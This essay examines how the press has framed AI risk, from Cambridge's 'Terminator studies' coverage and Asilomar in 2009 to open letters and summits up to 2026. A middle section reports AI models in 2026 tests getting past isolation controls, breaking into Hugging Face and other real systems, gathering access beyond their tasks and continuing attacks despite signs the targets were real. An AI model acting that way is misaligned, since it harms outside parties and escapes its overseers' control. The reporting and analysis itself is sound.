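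### What the centre gained and lost

The centre gained a great deal of attention even though, according to the Oxford employee, it had no staff and was still gathering seed money. The person who started the LessWrong thread had not heard of the centre an hour earlier, and joked that the number of people who knew the term "existential risk" must have doubled a few times that day.

The founders also got chances to explain themselves. WNYC Studios opened a radio interview with a clip from *The Terminator*, and the host joked that Martin Rees was no relation to Kyle Reese, the film's hero. But Rees was then able to argue that some catastrophes are bad enough to be frightening even at a small probability, and he listed nuclear war, bioterrorism and pandemics among them. Two months after the launch, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) gave Price's own account of meeting Tallinn. Even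 this account differed slightly from the university's. It put Tallinn's chance of dying in an AI accident "as high as" his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer, while the university's text had put it higher.

By the following summer, Tallinn had provided seed funding and Stephen Hawking had joined the centre's advisers. It is unclear whether the headlines influenced either decision.

The clearest harm was that the coverage left out other risks. A commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that Rees considered biological risks his main concern, but the AP story did not mention that the centre planned to study biology. The damage to the centre's standing is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have asked scientists or funders whether the coverage made them think less of it. Price had said that he wanted to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community", and he thought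 it an extra danger if serious researchers avoided it because it sounded like fiction, but the coverage made it sound more like fiction. *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, in the student newspaper The Mancunion, repeated a nickname for the new centre, and the association lasted. *The world's governments need to begin preparing for existential risk scenarios*, a later Irish Times article on the centre's research, again described an autonomous weapon that "suddenly went rogue", as in the Terminator films.

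### Terminator pictures

A picture editor illustrating a warning about a future AI system has nothing to photograph. Pictures of autonomous weapons have often been just as fanciful, even though drones exist. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, looked at the images that journalists, academics and campaigners use for military AI. Some showed white or metallic humanoids, often with red eyes, holding guns, pressing nuclear buttons or marching in ranks. These images often came from stock-photo libraries. Others showed soldiers in virtual-reality headsets against blue backgrounds of running code, or real military drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which is not an autonomous weapon. She described these themes without counting them, so her survey does not show how common each one is.

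Part of the explanation is money, since online outlets rely on free pictures and photographs from the US Department of Defense are in the public domain. Researchers often have no say in the images that editors and publishers put on their work. But people who want to regulate autonomous weapons use robot imagery too. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a robot mascot called David Wreckham, and in April 2024 diplomats arrived at a Vienna conference on regulating the weapons to find a cut-out of a metallic robot.

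The same picture misleads in different ways depending on which kind of "killer robot" the article is about. Nadibaidze cites Russell's objection that science-fiction images make autonomous weapons look like a matter for the future, when countries are already developing and using them. On loss of control, Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes the typical article as one with an "evil-looking robot carrying a weapon". That image suggests that robots will kill people because they have become conscious, evil or both, but the researchers' argument doesn't depend on either.

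Nadibaidze also objects, on both subjects, that pictures of robots rising against their makers present the harm as something that just happens and leave out the people who chose to build and use the machines. She would rather the pictures show those people, along with the soldiers and civilians the systems might affect. Her argument is about what the images imply, and she did not test how viewers respond to them. She also notes that many outlets have stopped using killer-robot pictures, and that some that still use them add a caption saying killer robots do not look like this.

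### Human-like verbs

Like a picture, a verb can suggest a character with intentions. To "turn on" someone is to betray them, to "escape" is to get out of confinement, and to "go rogue" is to stop obeying.

News headlines seem to describe technology in human terms more than research papers do. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduced a way to measure how human a text makes something sound. The method hides the technology's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". News headlines scored higher than research paper abstracts, even when the comparison covered only papers that news articles had cited. Typical verbs in the headlines that made technology sound human were "beat" and "fool".

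Human-like descriptions of AI may be less common in news writing than critics assume. Researchers at Iowa State University searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for human-like words used with AI. One of them, Mackiewicz, told News From The States that such words and AI "don't really pair as frequently" as earlier research and opinion pieces suggested. Ryazanov and colleagues found that human-like descriptions overall became slightly rarer after ChatGPT, although phrases such as "AI said" became markedly more common. That increase is fairly harmless, since chatbots do produce sentences.

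### "Rogue" models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, journalists had real incidents to report. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents in its tests had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. The testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

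OpenAI made the first announcement, on 21 July. Its title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", was bland, unlike Cambridge's vivid one. The models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) did not use the word "rogue", but it made the models sound rather human, describing them as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths" to pass a test.

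Several newsrooms introduced the word "rogue" and attributed it to OpenAI. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, followed that claim with a quotation from Sam Altman, who spoke only of "a significant security incident". TechSpot's headline, *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company*, also attributed the word to OpenAI. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), did too, and began by calling the attack the kind of development "once seen only in science fiction". The BBC did something similar in 2012, when it credited the Cambridge scientists with a warning about a robot uprising.

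Other headlines avoided the word "rogue". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was accurate and shorter than most. Time's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) was alarming, but it made the company the subject and so identified who was responsible. At the other extreme, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) summarised the story with the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own".

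None of these articles seems to have used a robot as its lead image. ABC News, Fatimah and The Week used OpenAI's logo, and Booth used a photograph of Altman. The science fiction was in the wording rather than the images, though a handful of articles can't establish a trend.

### The case against "rogue"

Critics of the word "rogue" mostly worry that it shifts blame from companies to their models. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the companies were in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". He wrongly attributed the word to OpenAI's announcement, though the announcement did describe the models as the ones acting. In the same article, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in weakening the safeguards, isolating the models badly and failing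 to watch them closely.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly supports Hutchins. It disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how much this mattered, and the tests resumed. A reader who knows only that the models "went rogue" would not suspect any of this.

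In October, Anika Collier Navaroli argued more broadly in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* that reporters who borrow human-like language from AI companies help to hide the flaws that people designed into the systems. She described a child in her family who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, and asked whether anyone would say that the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. She used the example to show that pattern recognition and persistence can look like something grander. The comparison fits the cleverness of what the models did better than it fits the trespassing, because hotel guests are allowed to use the Wi-Fi.

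She also cited the Associated Press's September warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) records similar earlier advice, which the agency's own July story had ignored by reporting that the technology "apparently decided on its own" to attack Hugging Face. The agency does accept that AI can act. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that its latest style guide describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously on someone's behalf.

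AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, an older and stricter checklist based on more than 50 news stories, lists attributing agency to AI first. This pitfall includes describing AI systems as acting independently of human supervision. Such descriptions were usually wrong when the checklist was written, before ChatGPT, but were often right in the 2026 incidents.

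### Testing the verbs

Readers can check the verbs against the testers' own findings. Both companies used "misaligned", the technical term for a system that pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend.

| Who ran the tests | How the models got onto the internet | What the testers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got round controls meant to isolate them | The models' actions were misaligned, and the incident was a "warning shot" |
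| Anthropic | A misconfiguration had left them connected, though their instructions said otherwise | The models' actions were misaligned and reckless, but always aimed at the assigned exercise |
| UK AI Security Institute | The testers had deliberately connected them | Risks from autonomy and deception had appeared unusually clearly in the real world |

The phrase "turn on" doesn't fit any of these incidents. Both companies traced the break-ins to the tests the models were trying to pass, and neither reported any hostility towards people.

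"Escape" fits OpenAI's incident, because the models got past a barrier. Engineers themselves speak of programs escaping from a sandbox, an isolated space for running them safely, though CEPA's *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?* objects that AI does not escape and that the trouble is an engineering problem. The word is wrong for the other incidents. Anthropic's models were already connected to the internet by mistake, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the British testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

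"Go rogue" is harder to judge because it can mean either doing serious things that nobody authorised or abandoning the task to pursue private ends. The first meaning fits, since OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The second mostly doesn't. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, but some of OpenAI's agents set aside their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the other agents. That behaviour is far from Skynet, but it is closer to the ordinary meaning of "rogue" than the word's critics allow.

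Some of those critics overcorrected. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth saying that the agents in Anthropic's case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That was a reasonable reading in early August, since Anthropic had said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation.

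In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In the most serious case, the model kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company had told the model to carry out a cyberattack exercise, but nobody had told it to ignore signs that the targets were real.

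These companies are judging their own products and have reasons to choose their words carefully. But two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of OpenAI's incident. The UK institute, which has no model to sell, said it had never before seen such risks "manifest this clearly" without specific prompting, according to a statement Ahmed reproduces. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. Someone who dismisses the reports because of the word "rogue" could miss that the testers found a real problem.

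The most misleading human-like verb in Anthropic's case was probably "believed". Unlike "rogue", it made the incidents sound like honest mistakes, and so less worrying than they were. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model had said.

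## How conferences, open letters and summits spread the alarm

Warnings about AI often reach journalists ready to print. Organisers invite guests to talk in private, a few of the guests draft a short text that nearly everyone can accept, and famous people sign it. Reporters then get the text, the names and a number for the headline. The organisers have a lot of influence over how the result looks, because they decide whose agreement counts when they choose the guests. They can also make a group seem more united than it is by cutting any sentence that someone objects to.

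Some events lack some of these parts. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers held a closed meeting but had no signed text to hand out, and The New York Times gave its story a headline close to the opposite of the panel's conclusion.

### The Asilomar panel of 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, led the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The society appointed 25 established researchers and asked them, among other things, to respond to public fears of losing control of intelligent machines. Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss how to do genetic engineering safely.

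Members of the AAAI panel were due to present highlights in public on 15 July at a conference in Pasadena, according to its programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The New York Times published John Markoff's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) ten days later. Horvitz and Selman did not publish their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), until August, so Markoff had to rely on what participants told him. His article and the report differ a good deal.

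| Subject | Interim report, August | Times article, July |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | "Relatively graceful", and somewhat disappointing to AI scientists | Scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances |
| Machines outsmarting people | "Overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever cleverer computers | Researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences |
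| Loss of control | Scepticism about it happening on a large scale | Scientists debating limits on research that might lead to it |
| Weapons | An example of a high-stakes decision that raises legal questions | Robots that can kill autonomously are here or will be soon |
| Crime | A reason for vigilance, though the chairs knew of no cases | A particular focus of the meeting |
| Jobs | No mention | A legitimate concern |
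| What to do | Tell the public that radical outcomes are unlikely, and study how to verify what complex systems will do | Guide research away from catastrophe, perhaps doing some of it in a high-security laboratory |

The headline was wrong. The panel did not think machines were about to outsmart people, and it wanted to share with the public "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Worse was a caption in the Times that read "Servant now, master later?" under a picture of a robot that could plug itself in to recharge.

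The article itself was fairer than its headline, which focused on a worry that most of the scientists rejected. By the sixth paragraph, it had reported that the scientists thought HAL was a long way off and mostly dismissed superintelligence. Horvitz told Markoff that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture. The scientists did worry about jobs, weapons and criminals who might use AI to imitate a human voice.

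The organisers' choice of Asilomar invited a comparison with the biologists who met there in 1975 after halting dangerous experiments, and the Times made it. In August, a few weeks after the article, Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They admitted wanting to echo the 1975 meeting but added that "the symbolism stops there", which reads like a correction to the Times.

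By then other outlets had taken up the story. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* asked whether people should be "quaking" in their boots and reported that a growing number of scientists said yes. Putting "invite-only" in the headline made an ordinary academic meeting sound sinister. Gizmodo also quoted an investor, Chris Dixon, who said the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by their lack of progress. That was much closer to the panel's own view. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a New Scientist piece headlined "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

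The panel's scepticism looks less justified now. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement warning of something very like an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, signed a statement accusing one of those companies of racing to build self-improving AI. Many prominent researchers would now accept the Times headline, though it misreported the panel's views in 2009.

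### From the Singularity Summits to Puerto Rico

The people whose predictions the panel doubted held their own conferences. Between 2006 and 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the Singularity Summits. The "singularity" is the moment when machines overtake people and change becomes too fast to follow. At the first summit, at Stanford, the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about it, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben were critical. The public could attend, and nobody tried to agree on a joint statement, so reporters could write about the speakers and their ideas but had no shared position to put in a headline.

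In January 2015, less than a year after its founding, the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico, along with people who had been warning that AI could cause human extinction. It kept journalists out so that the guests could speak freely. Afterwards it published an open letter with a list of research problems attached. The letter was mild and mostly optimistic. Its signatories thought AI might help to end disease and poverty, and they asked for more research on making it reliable because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

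Those signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, as well as Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel six years earlier. Signing was consistent with that panel's position, because it had also recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave. But a call for research makes dull news, and CNET told its readers that experts had signed the letter to protect mankind from machines. The letter's practical result was a $10 million gift from Musk to the institute, which by the summer had chosen 37 research projects to fund.

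In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the institute published a second letter, in which more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They feared an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs. They also warned that AI weapons might provoke a public backlash against their field, but they did not mention machines turning on people.

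The two letters were easy to confuse because they came from the same organisation in the same year, and Hawking and Musk had signed both. Some reports on the weapons letter also mentioned Hawking's recent comment to the BBC that full AI could end the human race, which was a different fear. Either letter could have contributed to the peak in killer-robot articles that Imbrie and colleagues found for that year.

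### Asilomar again, 2017

In January 2017 the institute brought more than a hundred people to Asilomar, where they discussed a long list of draft principles for AI. The organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported, on subjects from research funding to the sharing of wealth. One was that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves should be under strict safety and control measures. Another was that, because there was no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become.

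Some of the field had changed its mind since the 2009 meeting at the same place, after several years of fast progress, but the guests had changed too. A scientific society chose them in 2009, and an organisation devoted to extreme risks chose them in 2017. The 90% rule shows how much the 2017 guests agreed with one another, but it is little evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. Nine months before that meeting, the Times reporter Markoff (2016) noted that "a vast majority of artificial intelligence researchers" were more sceptical about the singularity than its enthusiasts.

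Thousands of people later signed the principles, and headline writers again singled out Musk and Hawking. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution.

### The two statements of 2023

The institute's best-known letter came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, contains questions about propaganda, automated jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people. The last is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" A person could sign because of one of these concerns without caring much about the others.

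Over 30,000 people signed the letter, among them Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but no lab announced a pause. At first anyone could type in a name, and the early list included false entries for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he hadn't signed. In the AI ethics community, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose work the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected the people AI companies were already exploiting.

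Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It is a single sentence of 22 words that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war" as a global priority. The stated aim was to help people voice concerns they found difficult to raise. The signatories did not have to say how likely extinction was, how it might happen, or what anyone should do about it.

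The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement. None of them had backed the letter calling for a pause, which would have interrupted their business. The statement also gave journalists a ready-made phrase, and The New York Times put "Risk of Extinction" in its headline. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit. The statement probably helped bring about the summit, though British officials had been discussing AI risk with the labs before it came out.

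The contrast between the two texts has persisted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported that the institute had also published a poll in which the public generally agreed. The Center for AI Safety newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. But the heads of the largest labs did not sign, and headlines like Nolan's named Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, before the scientists.

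Campaigners have also looked for allies outside technology. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as the Future of Life Institute. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a similar appeal.

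### Government summits, and what happened to "safety"

Sunak's summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first in a series, and the organisers soon dropped "safety" from the titles.

| Place and date | Official name | Where safety stood |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | The main subject. 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
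| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion. 16 companies made safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | One adjective among several in a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | The subject of one of seven working groups, under the motto of people, planet and progress |

Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak complaining that he had shut out the people AI affected most and that companies had too much influence. Later hosts widened both the guest list and the agenda. India, for example, wanted to discuss access to computing power and uses of AI in farming and health, which matter more to most countries than the behaviour of a few American models.

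At the 2025 Paris AI summit, the new American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not "AI safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Work on safety continued after the summits dropped the word. The International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, has continued, and the Seoul commitments gave outsiders something to hold companies to. But the summits no longer gave journalists a regular occasion to report that governments were worried. By the summer of 2026, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had given them a different one.

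### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

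The signatories were insiders, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. A copy of the list saved that day by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

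The signatories had asked for a way to slow AI development, but hadn't said that anyone should use it yet. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Stan (2026) reported this accurately in their headlines, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the text called for neither a stop nor a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

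Other stories dropped the distinction. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* corrected its headline in the first line. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, went further by opening with the claim that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and gave the actual request in the next paragraph.

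This was a smaller error than the one in 2009, and some signatories wanted what CNN described. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the statement's site that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The coverage also made almost no mention of robots, though ABC7's page linked to another story about a "so-called 'Skynet Day'".

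### How one text became evidence for the next

The phrase "pace the frontier" spread quickly. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that initiatives to pace the frontier were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". This was a stronger claim than the employees had made less than six weeks earlier, when they asked for tools that the world "may need".

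National leaders followed on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited the recent break-ins and warnings from leading scientists and executives about the pace of development. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could convene states when AI passed certain levels of capability. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day. The Finnish copy lists neither the United States nor China as a signatory.

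The warning gained standing as it spread. Employees made it in July, and by September heads of government were citing warnings like it as a reason to act. That may be reasonable, because politicians should listen to people who know the technology, and the break-ins were independent evidence. But these texts partly repeat the same warning, so counting each as a separate alarm overstates how many there were.

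On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the "action" summit of 2025, revived the term "safety". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call as groundwork. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks. Participating developers promise ways to shut down their models, including during training. They also promise to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Participating governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

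*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives as much space to the call's weaknesses as to its promises. The call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak to be effective. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all" of the roughly 50 participants, but the US did not sign, although its treasury secretary took part. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

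Sources differ even on the number of signatories. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. A likely reason is that the list remained open to new signatories, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

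### The statement against Anthropic

Nine days after the Paris Call, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying in its own interest, and its signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's extinction statement in 2023.

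The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a response to Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, which took place the next day. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, listed the center's complaints, including that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses.

The signatories are an unusual mixture. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres is a longstanding critic of the ideas behind the AI safety community. Hofstadter and McKibben, the critics at the first Singularity Summit, also signed. So did Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre that the press covered with references to the Terminator in 2012. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said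 in a statement that Constantin quoted that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

Constantin's article carried the headline "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO". One signatory, Judea Pearl, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on AI. The two Nobel laureates are Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist. Hart may be a good judge of how companies behave, but readers can't tell from the headline which of the winners know about AI.

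Investors were not put off. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and that the statement had passed 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

### Do signatures manufacture consensus?

Critics of open letters object that a long list of names can make a minority view look like the opinion of a profession. "Pacing the Frontier" is a good test of this objection because one can roughly count the labs' employees. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

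| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

About 4% of the workforce had signed on the first day, nearly half of them from a company whose head had also signed. These figures are rough, and the workforce includes sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) nevertheless described a "chilling consensus" among America's AI architects, and an activist told Nolan that there was "strong consensus" across the industry. Nobody asked the other 96%, who may have disagreed, not seen the statement, or preferred not to sign.

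The statement's wording makes its signatories seem to agree more than they do. Soares complained that "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that break out of tests today or to future machines that wipe out humanity, and that the drafters wanted readers to hear the first and signatories to mean the second. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, agreed that it was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but defended the ambiguity as necessary to get so many important people to sign. He is probably right that it was necessary, but it also makes the signatures better evidence that many people accept the request than of what they fear.

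Almost any side can collect signatures, too. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", Microsoft and its allies published a letter in favour of models that anyone can download and modify, arguing that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe. Willison counted 235 companies behind it, including OpenAI, which joined later and also endorsed the employees' statement.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave the best reply when he signed, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Worried researchers may keep quiet because each believes that the others are not worried. A public list can end that silence even if only a small share of them sign, because each can then see that the worry is respectable.

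The 4% who signed included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who know about unreleased systems that outsiders can't examine and were asking for help to restrain their own industry. Their signatures make it hard to maintain that only outsiders or film fans worry about losing control, although they don't show that the worry is correct. Two of the employers endorsed the text, so signing took less courage than it might have, but the 267 people who signed anonymously on the first day evidently saw some risk in signing.

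Readers can also check news coverage against a signed text, which they often can't do with a meeting like the one Horvitz and Selman held. Those who doubted the CNN headline in 2026 could look up the short statement behind it and see how the two differed. In July 2009, the panel had published nothing to compare with the Times article. Neither letters nor meetings can show how common a fear is among researchers. That requires surveying a sample that includes people who would never sign a letter.

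## How the people who warn are portrayed

Feature writers usually need one person to focus on, even when hundreds have signed an open letter. Over the past decade, journalists and commentators have portrayed the people who warn about AI as the same few characters: the prophet (often also an eccentric genius), the Luddite, the repentant scientist and the cult member. More recently, sceptics have been portrayed as deniers. The content analyses of AI news examined sources and tone but did not count these portrayals, so it is unclear how common each one is.

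The portrayal of a person who warns about AI matters more when they offer a judgement than when they offer an argument. Anyone can check the five steps of Russell's argument without knowing anything about Russell. But people who hear only that there is a 99.5% chance of AI killing them have just the speaker's judgement to go on, so it is fair to ask what sort of person the speaker is.

### The prophet and eccentric genius

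In November 2015 The New Yorker published *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller the year before. Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had the status of a "sage" in Silicon Valley, that he travelled abroad nearly every month to relay his "technological omens", and that his book had moments of "messianic urgency". He also reported that Bostrom avoided handshakes, wiped his cutlery under the tablecloth, played audiobooks at two or three times normal speed and kept 14 lamps in his office. For lunch Bostrom drank what he called his elixir, a purple-green mixture of vegetables, blueberries and whey powder.

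The same article describes a much less prophetic man. Bostrom did not think doomsday was imminent, and Khatchadourian compared his interest in risk to an insurance agent's. He disliked science fiction. In his book he warned that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote, "I don't know which ones." He also told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics avoided it because they did not want to look like cranks. The profile was fair to his ideas and gave his critics plenty of room, but the details about cutlery and elixirs can't have helped the subject lose that reputation.

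Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for more than 20 years, is portrayed similarly but with less reverence. Marantz (2024) introduced him in *O.K., Doomer*, another New Yorker feature, as a bearded man with a fedora, a "petulant demeanor" and a p(doom) of 99%. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. In September 2025, Kevin Roose of The New York Times called him Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher" in a profile that DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. According to Lawfare, the Times also called him "AI's prophet of doom".

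Yudkowsky at first resisted Roose's profile because he thinks rational people should care about ideas rather than personalities. The profile still describes how he left school after eighth grade and wrote a Harry Potter story longer than *War and Peace*. Before his book tour, he trimmed a beard of "rabbinical length" and replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap, a change he attributed to "observer feedback".

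A long profile has room for hard questions that a headline leaves out. Roose asked Yudkowsky, for example, whether researchers' progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models had made him more hopeful. Yudkowsky said that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated his theories, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. This answer is weak, and should count against him far more than the hat, because people have watched many rocks fall and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

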